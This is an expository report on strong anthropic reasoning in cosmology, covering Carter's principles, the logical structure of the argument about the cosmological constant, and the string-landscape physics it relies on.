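# Strong anthropic reasoning: its premises, its conditional conclusion and what it can show

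## What is strong anthropic reasoning and where does it come from?

Strong anthropic reasoning is a form of argument in cosmology from the existence of observers to conclusions about the numbers that govern the universe as a whole, such as the strength of gravity or the rate at which cosmic expansion speeds up. The label comes from the physicist Brandon Carter, who at a 1973 symposium distinguished a weak and a strong "anthropic principle" and warned that the strong one was more questionable. Its best-known use came later, when physicists used it to explain the small size of the cosmological constant. Philosophers and physicists still disagree about what the argument can establish, partly because they interpret Carter differently.

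### Parameters, selection effects and other universes

A physical theory usually contains some numbers that it does not derive. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, includes a constant, G, that sets how strongly masses attract one another. The theory does not determine the value of G, so physicists have to measure it. Such a number is called a fundamental parameter. The fine-structure constant, about 1/137, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, is another. A parameter would stop being fundamental if a deeper theory let physicists calculate it.

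The cosmological constant, written Λ, is a parameter in general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. A positive Λ makes the expansion of the universe accelerate. The most direct evidence for it comes from distant supernovae, and Koberinski, Falck and Smeenk (2022), in *Contemporary Philosophical Perspectives on the Cosmological Constant*, put its share of the universe's total mass-energy at about 70 per cent. Many physicists interpret Λ as the energy density of empty space, but naive calculations of this energy give a value some 120 orders of magnitude too large. Koberinski and colleagues also list the possibility that Λ is just a constant like G, whose measured value needs no further explanation.

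A selection effect is a bias in what we observe that comes from how we observe or who is observing. Earman (1987), in *The Sap Also Rises*, illustrates it with a fishing net. A catch of only fish over six inches long is poor evidence about the fish in the sea if smaller ones slip through the mesh. In anthropic reasoning, the bias comes from our own existence, since nobody observes conditions in which observers cannot live.

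A multiverse is a collection of many universes, or regions, with different parameter values. "Universe" ordinarily means everything there is, but Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Principles*, follows the philosopher John Leslie in using it to mean a huge region of spacetime that is more or less causally cut off from other such regions.

### Carter's three coincidences

The 1973 symposium, in Cracow, marked the 500th anniversary of Copernicus's birth. Carter (1974), in *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology*, used the occasion to object to "exaggerated subservience" to the Copernican principle. He agreed that we should not assume that we sit at the centre of the universe. What he rejected was the further assumption that our situation cannot be special in any respect. Life seems to need particular temperatures and a particular chemistry, and not every place and time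 provides them. (Roush (2003), in *Copernicus, Kant, and the anthropic cosmological principles*, disputes the framing, and counts the weak principle as an instance of Copernicanism.)

Carter's examples were three numerical coincidences from Hermann Bondi's book *Cosmology*. Other physicists had treated them as signs of new physics. Carter thought that physicists could have predicted all three from conventional physics, though two of the predictions required also using the fact that we exist. He worked in units that set G, the speed of light and Planck's constant equal to one, so that every quantity becomes a pure number. The mass of the proton, mₚ, is then very roughly 10⁻²⁰, and 1/mₚ³ is very roughly 10⁶⁰.

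The ordinary theory of star formation explains the coincidence about stars without reference to observers. Stars differ widely in size and colour, but each contains something like 10⁶⁰ protons and neutrons, which is about 1/mₚ³. A contracting cloud of gas keeps breaking up until the pieces are small enough for gas pressure to support them, and that happens at about the observed mass. Carter called this a prediction "of the traditional kind", whereas the physicist Pascual Jordan had thought that the coincidence called for a revolutionary cosmological explanation.

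### Dicke's argument and the weak principle

The next coincidence concerns the age of the universe, which astronomers can estimate from the expansion rate, H, since the age is roughly 1/H. In Carter's units 1/H also comes out near 10⁶⁰, and so near 1/mₚ³. This looks odd, because the age keeps growing while the mass of the proton stays constant. On the standard theory the two numbers can be close during only one epoch, and we happen to live in it. Paul Dirac proposed in 1937 that gravity weakens as the universe ages, at the rate needed to keep the two numbers close at all times.

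Robert Dicke answered in 1961 that observers like us could exist only at certain times. Our bodies contain elements heavier than helium, which stars make, so some stars must already have burned out. We also need a steady supply of energy, so some stars must still be burning. Both conditions hold only when the universe is about as old as the lifetime of a typical star. Carter estimated that lifetime from the physics of hydrogen burning and got about 1/mₚ³, or on the order of ten billion years. The coincidence therefore follows without any change in the strength of gravity.

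Earman sets the dispute out in terms of probability. Let C be the coincidence, D Dirac's theory and S the standard one. At first sight

Pr(C | D) ≈ 1, while Pr(C | S) ≪ 1,

so that C strongly favours Dirac. Now add L, the proposition that life such as ours exists at present. Given L, the coincidence is to be expected on either theory:

Pr(C | D and L) ≈ Pr(C | S and L) ≈ 1.

The advantage disappears. *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (Carter 1983) compares the mistake to blaming mice rather than rats for missing grain because the first animal caught was a mouse, when the barn had only a mousetrap. Earman adds that the full comparison also includes Pr(L | D) and Pr(L | S), which users of the argument tend to forget. The two theories therefore come out equal only if neither makes life much more probable than the other does.

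This is the pattern behind the weak anthropic principle. Carter writes that we must "be prepared to take account of the fact" that our location is "necessarily privileged to the extent of being compatible with our existence as observers". Location here includes time as well as place. The theory and its parameters stay fixed, and the only question is where in the universe we should expect to find ourselves. The principle has held up well in its original case. In *Anthropic principle in cosmology*, a 2004 talk, Carter reported that later work had shown "rather conclusively" that gravity does not weaken as Dirac predicted.

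### The limit on curvature and the strong principle

The remaining coincidence is that the average density of matter in the universe, ρ, is about H². General relativity allows space to be curved, and the equations of the expanding universe relate its curvature, K, to ρ and the expansion rate, H. Given those equations, "ρ is about H²" means that K is at present no larger than about ρ. Carter derived this by bounding the curvature from both sides.

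Too much positive curvature would make the universe stop expanding and collapse (in the models that he used, which contain no cosmological constant). If stars are to live out their lives before the collapse, the universe must last at least as long as a typical star, 1/mₚ³. Carter described the universe by two numbers that stay constant as it expands: η, the density of protons and neutrons divided by the cube of the temperature of the background radiation, and κ, the curvature divided by the square of that temperature. If matter comes to outweigh radiation, the square of the universe's total lifetime is about η²mₚ²/κ³. Requiring the lifetime to reach 1/mₚ³ gives

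κ³ ≲ η²mₚ⁸.

The existence of galaxies limits how strong negative curvature could have been. On the conventional account, galaxies grew from regions slightly denser than their surroundings. These regions could start growing into galaxies only once matter dominated and was free of the radiation's pressure. If negative curvature had been strong then, the universe would have expanded so energetically that the denser regions kept spreading out, and there would be no galaxies and presumably no stars or life. So any negative curvature must have been very small compared with the density at that time.

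Together the two limits yield the coincidence, provided that η is not enormously larger than its measured value. Carter took η from observation. It is close to the square root of mₚ, a coincidence he called "much more striking and fundamental" than the one he had just derived, but he did not explain it. The derivation therefore restricts one parameter while others keep their measured values.

Strong anthropic reasoning restricts a property of the whole universe, and Carter needed a different principle to justify it. His strong anthropic principle is that the universe, along with its fundamental parameters, "must be such as to admit the creation of observers" at some stage. He summed it up with a play on Descartes, *cogito ergo mundus talis est* (I think, therefore the world is such as it is).

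### A restriction, an explanation and a probability

Carter did not claim that the curvature limit explains why space has the curvature it has. He wrote that a weak prediction like Dicke's can amount to a complete physical explanation, but a strong one remains "not completely satisfying from a physicist's point of view", even if it is rigorously derived, because someone may still find a deeper theory behind the relation. His example was a possible theory in which the curvature has to be exactly zero. At this stage, the strong principle shows only that the parameter lies within certain limits, because observers exist.

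Carter says one can turn the restriction into an explanation by thinking, "as a last resort", in terms of a "world ensemble", a collection of universes with every conceivable combination of initial conditions and fundamental constants. Observers can exist only in some of these universes, which he calls the "cognizable subset". Deriving a limit from our existence then means showing that every universe in this subset respects the limit. It is no surprise that ours does too, since we could not have found ourselves outside this subset.

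A further kind of prediction requires a probability measure on the ensemble, which is a rule that assigns a weight to each combination of parameters before observers are considered. If one can define such a measure, one could argue that a feature occurs in *most* of the cognizable subset, even if not in all of it.

Carter's illustration is the weakness of gravity. Hydrogen-burning stars come in two main sorts: blue giants, which lose energy mainly by radiation, and red dwarfs, which carry it outwards by convection. Both sorts exist only because the strength of gravity lies near a critical value. If gravity were somewhat stronger, all such stars would be blue. Carter suggested that planets may form only around stars that have passed through a strongly convective phase, though he admitted that this was highly speculative. Stronger gravity would then mean no planets and presumably no observers.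 But this sets only an upper limit, which gravity a billion times weaker than ours would also satisfy. To explain why gravity lies so close to the limit, Carter had to suppose that the measure favours strengths near one, which in his units is enormously strong. Most universes with observers would then lie just below the limit, as ours does.

The 1974 paper does not explain where such a measure would come from. According to Bettini, in *Anthropic Reasoning in Cosmology*, Carter said in a 1970 talk at Princeton that assigning one "presents a deep problem", though he thought that tight enough limits on the cognizable subset would largely avoid it. Ellis (2011), in *Editorial note to "Large number coincidences and the anthropic principle in cosmology"*, also separates the bare deduction from the explanation by an ensemble, and observes that the second has become the most common interpretation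 of the strong principle. This seems to be a large part of why the literature is so hard to follow, since an author can defend the deduction, which assumes very little, and leave readers thinking that the ensemble has been defended too.

In the 1983 paper, Carter declined to defend the strong principle with the conviction he thought the weak one deserved. One worry was that future theories might leave no parameters free to vary. Another was that we know so little about other possible forms of life that the limits might not be where our own case suggests. (Dicke's argument avoids this second worry because it requires only that *we* depend on a star and a planet.) By then Carter also held that the strong principle could make no predictions without a hypothetical ensemble, which he called "not particularly plausible". He had said from the start that he would be happier if a deeper mathematical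 theory fixed the constants. But he allowed that one might have to take the ensemble seriously, "even if one did not like it", if strict anthropic limits kept turning up while attempts at such a theory kept failing.

### What "must" means

Much of the later confusion comes from the word "must" in Carter's strong principle. Someone who sees wet umbrellas in a hallway and says it must have been raining is inferring that it rained, not claiming that the rain was inevitable. Bostrom points out that Carter's "must" can be read either way, as marking what follows from the evidence of our existence or as asserting some prior metaphysical or theological necessity. Carter's use of the principle fits the first reading, because he takes observers as given and infers the curvature from their existence.

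John Barrow and Frank Tipler went much further than Carter in their 1986 book *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*. They worded their strong principle much like his but offered three interpretations of it: that the universe was designed to produce observers, that observers are necessary to bring it into being, or that our universe could not exist without an ensemble of others. None of these describes a selection effect. Each had also published a bolder version of his own. Barrow's, "The Universe must contain life", implies that life exists, whereas Carter's wording requires only that the universe permit it.

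Earman calls the stronger idea a "reality principle", on which no world can be actual unless it contains life or at least makes life possible. The philosopher George Gale had credited Carter with it, and Carter replied in 1983 that he wished to dissociate himself from it "vigorously". He later called the belief that the universe was designed for our kind of life a "finality principle", and said it contradicted what he had intended. That makes sense, because a selection effect offers a rival explanation of the facts that people cite as signs of design. The history also supports him. Bettini finds the idea of many worlds in anthropic arguments from the beginning, while readings in terms of purpose became common only after Barrow and Tipler's book. Azhar and Linnemann (2025), in *Rethinking the Anthropic Principle*, report wide agreement that people have misinterpreted Carter's strong principle,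 and they set the metaphysical and theological versions aside.

*The Trouble with "Puddle Thinking"* (2021) notes that Barrow and Tipler's weak principle combines Carter's weak and strong principles, so later writing may call an argument about the constants of nature "weak". This report follows Carter's division, calling an argument weak if it concerns our location within a universe whose parameters are given, and strong if it concerns the parameters themselves. The division is not perfectly sharp, because a region with its own parameter values can count either as a separate universe or as a distant part of ours.

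Azhar and Linnemann use the cosmological constant, Λ, as their example of a strong argument. A large positive Λ would drive matter apart before stars could form, and a large negative one would make the universe collapse before they formed. Steven Weinberg turned this kind of reasoning into a numerical bound. Koberinski and colleagues argue that the supposed anthropic prediction of Λ is better thought of as a plausible constraint that motivates a solution to the cosmological constant problem, the mismatch between the calculated and measured values of Λ.

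## What are the three premises and what follows from them?

Koberinski and colleagues reduce strong anthropic reasoning to a single line. They know that the literature contains many versions of the strong principle, but they think that the differences do not affect their criticism, which applies to any argument with this structure:

(SpecPhys ∧ Multiverse ∧ Anthropic) → {Aᵢ} ∈ Δ.

The symbol ∧ means "and", → means "if … then", and ∈ means "lies in". {Aᵢ} is the set of fundamental parameters under discussion, with the values they have in our universe. The subscript i numbers them, so A₁ might be Λ and A₂ the fine-structure constant. Δ, the permitted range, is the set of values compatible with the existence of observers. It is a stretch of the number line if there is one parameter, or a region in a space with one dimension per parameter if there are several.

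If some speculative theory that lets the parameters vary is true, many universes exist, and observers like us exist, then the parameters of our universe lie in the range that permits observers.

### What each premise adds

SpecPhys, short for "speculative physics", is the assumption that some unconfirmed theory is true and lets the parameters vary. Koberinski and colleagues mention string theory, which treats particles as tiny vibrating strings, and eternal inflation, in which a very rapid expansion of space never stops everywhere and keeps producing new regions. Hartle (2004), in *Anthropic Reasoning and Quantum Cosmology*, explains that the argument needs a theory before it can use the existence of observers, because only a theory can determine whether and how a parameter can vary. If the theory fixes the parameter at one value, the existence of observers cannot restrict it further.

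The word "vary" can mean two things here. Counterfactual variation means that universes with other values of a constant are possible, but they need not exist. For example, Newton's equations make sense with any value of the gravitational constant G, so a physicist can work out how the planets would move if gravity were twice as strong. Several well-established theories allow this kind of variation. Actual variation means that regions with different values exist, and so far only speculative theories appear to produce it.

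Aguirre (2001), in *The Cold Big-Bang Cosmology as a Counter-example to Several Anthropic Arguments*, requires that the parameters actually take a range of values in a "physically realized ensemble", not just that they could have been different. He adds that he does not mean an ensemble of imaginary copies of one system, which is how physicists often use the word.

Stoeger, Ellis and Kirchner, in *Multiverses and Cosmology*, describe the gap between the two senses mathematically. They define a distribution function on the space of all possible universes to indicate which ones exist. Many different functions, and so many different multiverses, are compatible with the same space. The Multiverse premise is that many universes or regions with different parameter values exist, but it does not specify which ones.

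Stoeger and colleagues use "multiverse" only for causally disconnected universes, but the schema also covers distant regions of a single spacetime. Earman observes that in that case the strong principle becomes a broader version of the weak one.

Most defenders of a multiverse treat it as a consequence of their preferred theory. Koberinski and colleagues list the multiverse as a separate premise because physicists still debate whether these theories generate one. One can also assume a multiverse without choosing a theory. Smeenk (2013), in *Predictability Crisis in Early Universe Cosmology*, notes that Weinberg did not endorse any particular multiverse when he derived his bound on Λ in 1987. Weinberg listed four proposals, any of which would have served.

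Anthropic is the assumption that observers like us exist, which nobody is likely to deny. Some writers make the stronger claim that observers *must* exist, but the derivation doesn't require it.

### A dial with a thousand settings

Suppose a theory gives every universe a dial, which is fixed at a whole number from 1 to 1000 when the universe forms. Suppose also that every setting occurs in some universe, and that observers exist, including us. These three assumptions are simplified versions of SpecPhys, Multiverse and Anthropic. Together they imply only that our dial reads between 1 and 1000. To narrow that range, we also need to know how the dial affects life. If observers arise only in universes where it reads between 40 and 60, then our dial reads between 40 and 60.

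This restriction rules out 979 of the thousand settings, but the premises give no reason to prefer any of the 21 that remain. Every premise is true if our dial reads 41, and also if it reads 58. A statement follows from a set of premises only if it is true in every situation where they are all true, and "our dial reads 50" is false in 20 of the 21 remaining situations. "Our dial reads something close to 50" does not follow either, because nothing in the premises favours the middle of the range.

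Favouring some readings over others would require further information, such as how many universes have each setting and how many observers live in them. Even that might not single out a value. Weinstein (2005) points out in *Anthropic reasoning and typicality in multiverse cosmology and string theory* that if a parameter can take a very large number of values compatible with observers, each value has a tiny probability. We should then expect no particular outcome, and narrowing the range requires an added assumption, usually that we are typical observers.

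The details of the ensemble can also change the answer. If the process that sets the dials never sets one above 45, ours must read between 40 and 45. If it never sets one between 40 and 60, there are no observers, and the premises contradict one another. The schema's only assumption about the ensemble is that many universes exist, which is too vague to give either result.

### Three unstated premises

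The statement about 40 and 60 does most of the work in this example, yet it is not part of SpecPhys, Multiverse or Anthropic as Koberinski and colleagues define them. It is a bridge from parameter values to habitability. Written out in full, the reasoning is:

1. In every universe of the ensemble, if there are observers, the parameters lie in Δ.
2. Our universe belongs to the ensemble.
3. There are observers in our universe.
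4. So the parameters of our universe lie in Δ.

Line 1, the bridge, gives a necessary condition for observers. Physicists cannot calculate where observers would arise, so they use a simpler proxy. Hartle lists candidates in roughly decreasing order of complexity, from human beings and carbon-based life down to "at least one galaxy" and a universe more than five billion years old. Bounds on Λ use the galaxy and age conditions.

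A simple condition of this kind is safe if observers need it. If every universe with observers contains a galaxy, the range that permits galaxies includes the whole range that permits observers. It may also be wider, in which case the conclusion is less precise than it could be but still true. If observers can exist without the condition, the calculated range may be too narrow. Schellekens (2013), in *Life at the Interface of Particle Physics and String Theory*, warns against one such mistake, treating something essential for *our* life as essential for life in general.

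Restricting the argument to observers like us reduces this danger, as it did for Dicke. But "observers" must then mean the same thing in lines 1 and 3. This is hard to ensure, since Azhar and Linnemann hold that Carter's phrase "our presence as observers" has no unique interpretation.

The argument needs line 2, even though it may look too obvious to state. Suppose our universe did not come from the process that sets the dials and obeys different physics. Universes with dials could still exist, with observers arising in them only when the dial is between 40 and 60, while a dial in our own universe read 700. The existence of observers somewhere in the ensemble implies only that *some* universe has its dial between 40 and 60. Smolin (2004), in *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle*, states this assumption in his version of the argument, which begins "We live in one member of a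 multiverse".

The remaining assumption concerns what else may change. Roush pictures the masses of the electron and the neutron as two knobs that one can turn while everything that does not depend on them stays the same. Turning up the electron knob soon leads to a point where no setting of the neutron knob gives stable atomic nuclei. The permitted range for the neutron mass therefore depends on the electron mass and can shrink to nothing.

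A range can also grow if other physical quantities change. Weinberg's upper limit on Λ assumes that the rest of physics stays the same, but Smeenk notes that a universe with a larger Λ could still form galaxies if its early density variations were stronger.

A second dial, running from 1 to 200, illustrates the effect on the argument. Suppose observers arise only where the original dial's reading is within 10 of five times the new dial's reading. If the new dial reads 10, the permitted range for the original is 40 to 60, as before. If the new dial reads 100, the range is 490 to 510. If both vary freely, every reading of the original dial from 1 to 1000 is compatible with observers for some reading of the new one. The premises still restrict the pair tightly, because each reading of the original dial allows at most five readings of the new one, but they no longer restrict the original dial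 on its own.

We could look at the new dial. If it reads 10, our original dial must read between 40 and 60. Carter's limit on the curvature of space relied in the same way on the measured value of η. This seems a good way to reach a limit on our own universe, but it makes the measured value an extra premise, which the argument does not explain. Someone who wants to explain both readings by the existence of observers has to let both dials vary. Aguirre makes a related complaint about attempts to explain several parameters anthropically. He argues that keeping the other parameters at their observed values is consistent only if one assumes that the attempt will succeed and that those values will prove to be close to the most probable ones.

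When several parameters change together, the permitted values may also fall into separate regions. Aguirre constructed model universes in which some parameters differ from ours by orders of magnitude, but which could apparently still contain long-lived stars with planets. Koberinski and colleagues take this as a reason for caution about the whole conditional. Its conclusion may have to be

{Aᵢ} ∈ Δ ∨ Δ′ ∨ Δ″ ∨ …,

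where ∨ means "or", instead of a single region around the observed values. A physicist who explored only the neighbourhood of our own parameters would then be using a false bridge. The resulting claim about our universe would still be true, but only because the physicist had started from its measured values.

### The conditional and the range

Anyone can accept the schema without believing in string theory or other universes. Similarly, one can accept that a train will reach York by eleven if it leaves at nine and the line is clear, without knowing whether it left at nine. Accepting the conditional commits one only to a connection between the premises and the range, not to the claim that {Aᵢ} lies in Δ in our universe.

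Inferring the consequent from the conditional requires modus ponens, the rule that Q follows from "if P then Q" and P. Here P is the conjunction of SpecPhys, Anthropic and Multiverse, so someone with good grounds for the first two but none for Multiverse cannot infer Q this way.

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. With lines 1 to 3 in place, the strong anthropic argument is valid, but this doesn't establish its conclusion because the premises could be false. Dàvila (2026), in *A critical analysis of cosmological typicality and the anthropic principle*, reaches a similar verdict on Weinberg's reasoning about Λ, which also uses probabilities. He finds it internally coherent given its assumptions, but thinks its predictive force depends on substantive commitments. Even if the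 strong anthropic argument is sound, it justifies believing in the range only for someone who has good reason to accept all the premises. Anyone else can conclude only that the range follows if the premises are true.

Some invented numbers show how much the conjunction costs. Suppose that a physicist gives SpecPhys a probability of 0.4, gives Multiverse a probability of 0.5 if SpecPhys is true, and is certain of Anthropic and of the unstated premises. The conjunction then has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The argument obliges her to have at least that much confidence that Λ lies in the permitted range, and no more. If she is almost sure that it does, as she may well be, her confidence must come from somewhere else, such as measurements of Λ. (She cannot use those measurements to establish the premises by simply reversing the argument, which would be the fallacy of affirming the consequent.)

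In standard logic, a conditional written with → counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. So if every theory that could serve as SpecPhys is false, the schema is true for any range Δ, even an absurd one. A particular Δ is worth discussing because of the bridge, which is the physics that connects it to observers.

### The argument from well-supported physics

Koberinski and colleagues contrast the schema with what they consider a legitimate anthropic argument. Its first premise is that if the universe is hospitable to beings like us and our best-supported physical theories are correct, then {Aᵢ} lies in Δ. Its second premise is that the universe is hospitable to beings like us. It concludes that {Aᵢ} lies in Δ. They present this as modus ponens, although strictly it needs a third premise, that our best-supported theories are correct.

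This argument would count as strong by Carter's division, since it concerns parameters, but Koberinski and colleagues call it weak because it relies on neither speculative physics nor other universes. General relativity lets a physicist calculate what would happen if Λ were larger, and the bridge requires only this kind of counterfactual variation.

The argument also does not depend on observers as such. One could replace "beings like us" with a flower, a rock or a neutron star, and the reasoning would be just as good, though the range might be different. For example, the astronomer Fred Hoyle reasoned that because carbon is plentiful and the big bang could not have made it, stars must have. Stars could make it only if the carbon nucleus had a certain excited state, called a resonance, so Hoyle predicted one, and experimenters found it.

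People often cite this as a success for anthropic reasoning, because our bodies contain carbon. Smolin disagrees, and asks which step we would question if the resonance had not turned up. We would check the calculation or look for another source of carbon, but we would not doubt that life needs carbon. That claim plays no part in the derivation, which begins with the observed abundance of carbon. Smolin thinks a premise about a multiverse would be equally unnecessary here. Schellekens adds that Hoyle did not connect the abundance of carbon with life until much later.

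Koberinski and colleagues regard weak and strong anthropic reasoning as different types of reasoning. Their purposes do differ, but the two arguments have the same logical form, because anyone who can assert the schema's three premises can infer its conclusion by modus ponens. As arguments, they differ in how well we can support their premises. If the weak argument's conclusion turned out to be false, physicists would learn that either their best theories or their derivation of the range contained an error, since we plainly exist. They could draw that lesson because they already have extensive evidence for general relativity and for the standard model of particle physics, the accepted theory of the known particles. They have no comparable evidence for string theory or eternal inflation.

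## What speculative physics does the argument assume?

The strong anthropic argument applies to Λ only if SpecPhys allows Λ to differ from one region to another. The possible values of Λ must lie close enough together that some fall in the permitted range, Δ. Some physical process must also produce regions with these values, since a value that occurs nowhere adds no universe to the ensemble. Most defenders of the argument rely on string theory for the values and on eternal inflation for the process.

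The possible values of the energy density of empty space must be very close together. In Planck units, which Carter used, the observed value is roughly 10⁻¹²⁰, and *Quantization of Four-form Fluxes and Dynamical Neutralization of the Cosmological Constant* (Bousso and Polchinski, 2000) puts the permitted range at about −10⁻¹²⁰ to 10⁻¹¹⁸. If a theory's possible values were a millionth of a unit apart, almost certainly none would fall in that range.

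### How fluxes give Λ many values

String theory requires more dimensions of space than the three we see. M-theory, a closely related theory, has eleven dimensions of spacetime, seven more than we observe. Physicists usually propose that the extra dimensions are too small to notice. Their size and shape, together with the fields inside them, determine which particles and forces we observe and how much energy empty space contains. An arrangement at a local minimum of energy is called a vacuum, and the collection of all vacua is called the string landscape. The same equations apply throughout the landscape, but each vacuum has its own effective constants.

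Bousso and Polchinski showed how the landscape could contain closely spaced values of Λ. They used fluxes, which are fields rather like magnetic fields that thread the extra dimensions. In the four large dimensions, a flux just adds a constant positive amount to the energy density of empty space. It comes in whole-number units, because otherwise the quantum mechanics of the membranes that carry the corresponding charge would be inconsistent. (Paul Dirac had used similar reasoning to relate electric and magnetic charge.) With J different fluxes, the energy density is

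λ = λ_bare + ½(n₁²q₁² + n₂²q₂² + … + n_J²q_J²).

Here λ plays the role of Λ, and λ_bare is the contribution from everything except the fluxes. Each n is a whole number, and each q sets the size of one unit of its flux. If λ_bare is negative, the fluxes can cancel nearly all of it.

A single flux cannot do this accurately enough. Near the point of cancellation, changing n by one changes λ by about q√(2|λ_bare|). Even in the most favourable case that Bousso and Polchinski considered, this step is about 10⁻⁷⁵, which is 45 orders of magnitude too large.

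Several fluxes do much better. In an invented example, λ_bare is −1 and q₁², q₂² and q₃² are 0.30, 0.26 and 0.14, so the fluxes contribute 0.15n₁², 0.13n₂² and 0.07n₃².

| Fluxes available | Smallest positive λ | Values of n |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.35 | 3 |
| Two | 0.12 | 2, 2 |
| Three | 0.01 | 2, 1, 2 |

With three fluxes, the best combination is −1 + 0.60 + 0.13 + 0.28 = 0.01. The total can be smaller than any single contribution because there are many sums to choose from. This works only if the q² values are not simple multiples of one another, since otherwise the same sums would recur.

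To estimate the spacing in general, Bousso and Polchinski treat each combination of fluxes as a point on a J-dimensional grid. The energy density is close to zero when the point's distance from the origin is close to √(2|λ_bare|), so the task is to count the grid points in a thin spherical shell. The typical spacing between values of λ comes out as

Δλ ≈ D q₁q₂…q_J / (ω |2λ_bare|^(J/2 − 1)),

where ω is the surface area of a sphere of radius one in J dimensions and D is the number of combinations that share the same λ. The product of the q's makes the spacing tiny even if no single q is. With 100 fluxes and λ_bare near the Planck scale, each q need only be about 10⁻¹·⁶, or one-fortieth. With six fluxes, each would have to be about 10⁻²⁰.

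Two simplifications make this result optimistic. D may be large, because reversing the sign of any n leaves λ unchanged and a symmetrical shape produces many more repeated values of λ. Bousso and Polchinski did not know how to estimate D for a realistic shape. They also held the geometry of the extra dimensions fixed, although fluxes exert forces that change the geometry and therefore the sizes of the q's.

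### Where 10⁵⁰⁰ comes from

The number of fluxes depends on the shape of the extra dimensions. In M-theory there is one flux for each independent three-dimensional "hole", plus one more. A seven-dimensional torus has 35 such holes and therefore 36 fluxes, while more complicated shapes can have hundreds. If a shape has 500 fluxes and each can take about ten values, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰ combinations.

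Sujay Ashok and Michael Douglas made such estimates more rigorous in 2004. The fluxes' charge must cancel against other sources in the extra dimensions, which limits how large the fluxes can be. The number of vacua is then roughly the volume of the allowed region of the grid. Estimates of this kind vary enormously, and in 2015 Washington Taylor and Yi-Nan Wang estimated about 10²⁷²⁰⁰⁰ for a single geometry. These are all counts of solutions to approximate equations. Nobody has shown that 10⁵⁰⁰ vacua, or any comparable number, are long-lived and have a positive Λ.

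Most of the variety among vacua has to come from different choices of fluxes. *On the Field Excursion Bound* (2025) assumes that anthropic selection needs about 10¹⁵⁰ vacua, and argues that any one choice of fluxes gives only a few, bunched together. A typical choice would then have no vacuum in the permitted range. This is compatible with Bousso and Polchinski's mechanism, which gets its closely spaced values by changing the fluxes, but it makes the argument depend heavily on that part of the theory.

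### What a long-lived vacuum with positive Λ requires

The extra dimensions can change size and shape, and each independent way of doing so appears in four dimensions as a field called a modulus. Unless something holds the moduli in place, the "constants" will drift. A positive energy is hard to maintain because it typically falls towards zero as the extra dimensions grow, so they tend to keep growing. An energy barrier can stop this growth, but the moduli will eventually escape by quantum tunnelling. Physicists therefore look for metastable vacua, which decay slowly. *Recent progress on inflation and dark energy from string theory* (2026) points out that such a vacuum must last longer than the universe's present age to describe our universe.

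In 2003, Shamit Kachru, Renata Kallosh, Andrei Linde and Sandip Trivedi proposed a way to build a vacuum with a positive Λ, now known as KKLT. Fluxes fix the shape of the extra dimensions, and subtler quantum effects fix their size. For these effects to matter, the fluxes' contribution to the superpotential, a quantity that helps determine the energy, has to be extremely small. This produces a vacuum with a negative Λ. Adding an anti-D3-brane, an object with positive energy, then raises Λ above zero. The brane's full energy would destroy the barrier, so it has to sit in a strongly warped region, or throat, which reduces that energy exponentially.

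Physicists took two decades to assemble all these ingredients in explicit examples. In *Candidate de Sitter Vacua* (2024), Liam McAllister, Andreas Schachner and two colleagues constructed 33,371 compactifications, each a specific arrangement of the extra dimensions with a throat and one anti-D3-brane. Five had a metastable vacuum with positive Λ and every modulus fixed. They showed this only at leading order, including the largest terms in the equations but leaving out many smaller corrections. In *TASI Lectures on de Sitter Vacua* (2025), McAllister and Schachner write that going beyond leading order will require fundamental advances in what physicists can compute. They also think that assessing the anthropic proposal probably requires building parts of the landscape in full detail, "a task that has just begun". Physicists can infer almost nothing from five candidates about how densely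 the values of Λ are spaced.

### The dispute over positive Λ

Critics doubt that even these candidates will survive the corrections. Some conjecture that no consistent theory of quantum gravity has metastable vacua with positive Λ. The accelerating expansion would then have to come from quintessence, a field whose energy changes slowly over time. *Recent progress on inflation and dark energy from string theory* contrasts this with a more cautious view, which rules out these vacua only at extremes such as very weak interactions or very large extra dimensions, and allows them in between.

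Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a reliable calculation. Zigdon (2026), in *de Sitter in String Theory vs. Gibbons & Hawking*, observes that the proposed constructions lack a parameter that can be made arbitrarily small to justify ignoring the remaining terms. McAllister and Schachner reply that no isolated vacuum could meet this standard. In a finite landscape, each vacuum has a fixed interaction strength, and one of these values is the smallest. They think it is enough to estimate the next correction and check that it is small. This seems a fair answer to the general objection, but the particular corrections still have to be computed, and *Dark energy from string theory* (2026) reports that problems of control remain.

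Zigdon also offers a new argument against positive Λ in perturbative string theory, where one starts from a classical solution and adds successively smaller corrections. Suppose the theory has a solution in which the large dimensions form de Sitter space, the spacetime of an otherwise empty universe with positive Λ, and the extra dimensions form a smooth closed space. Replacing time with an imaginary number turns de Sitter space into a sphere, so the whole solution becomes a closed space with no boundary. Physicists derive a theory's equations from a quantity called the action. In classical string theory, a solution's action depends only on its boundary, so here the action must be zero.

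This conflicts with a 1977 proposal by Gary Gibbons and Stephen Hawking. They assigned the horizon of de Sitter space an entropy of A/4G, where A is the horizon's area, and derived it from a nonzero classical action. Either perturbative string theory has no de Sitter solution, or this entropy formula fails there. Zigdon favours keeping the entropy, partly because the corresponding entropy of black holes survives similar corrections.

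The argument does not rule out KKLT, which relies on effects outside perturbation theory. Zigdon mentions such effects as a possible way around it, but expects them to be too small to help when strings interact weakly and space is only gently curved. Another response is to describe de Sitter space as an excited state rather than a vacuum, as *Realisation of de Sitter space as an excited state in string theory* (2026) does. It is unclear whether such states would form a landscape suitable for the anthropic argument.

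Zigdon cites recent results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps the positions of galaxies. These results favour an acceleration of the universe's expansion that weakens with time. If that is right, our universe may not need a vacuum with a constant positive Λ, but the anthropic argument would need a different account of what varies between regions.

### The count of vacua with negative Λ

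Vacua with negative Λ are easier to find, because they can keep supersymmetry, a symmetry between two classes of particles that simplifies the calculations and that a positive Λ always breaks. In December 2025, Baykara, Tomasiello and Vafa, in *Counting AdS Vacua* (2025), studied how many of these vacua there are. Since some families are infinite, they asked how the number grows as one admits vacua with Λ closer and closer to zero. In the examples they analysed, it grows as a power:

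N ∼ |Λ|⁻ᵇ.

For four large dimensions, b is 2/3 in the most supersymmetric case and 14/5 in one of the less supersymmetric classes. If Λ can be as close to zero as 10⁻¹²⁰, these formulas give about 10⁸⁰ and 10³³⁶ vacua, respectively.

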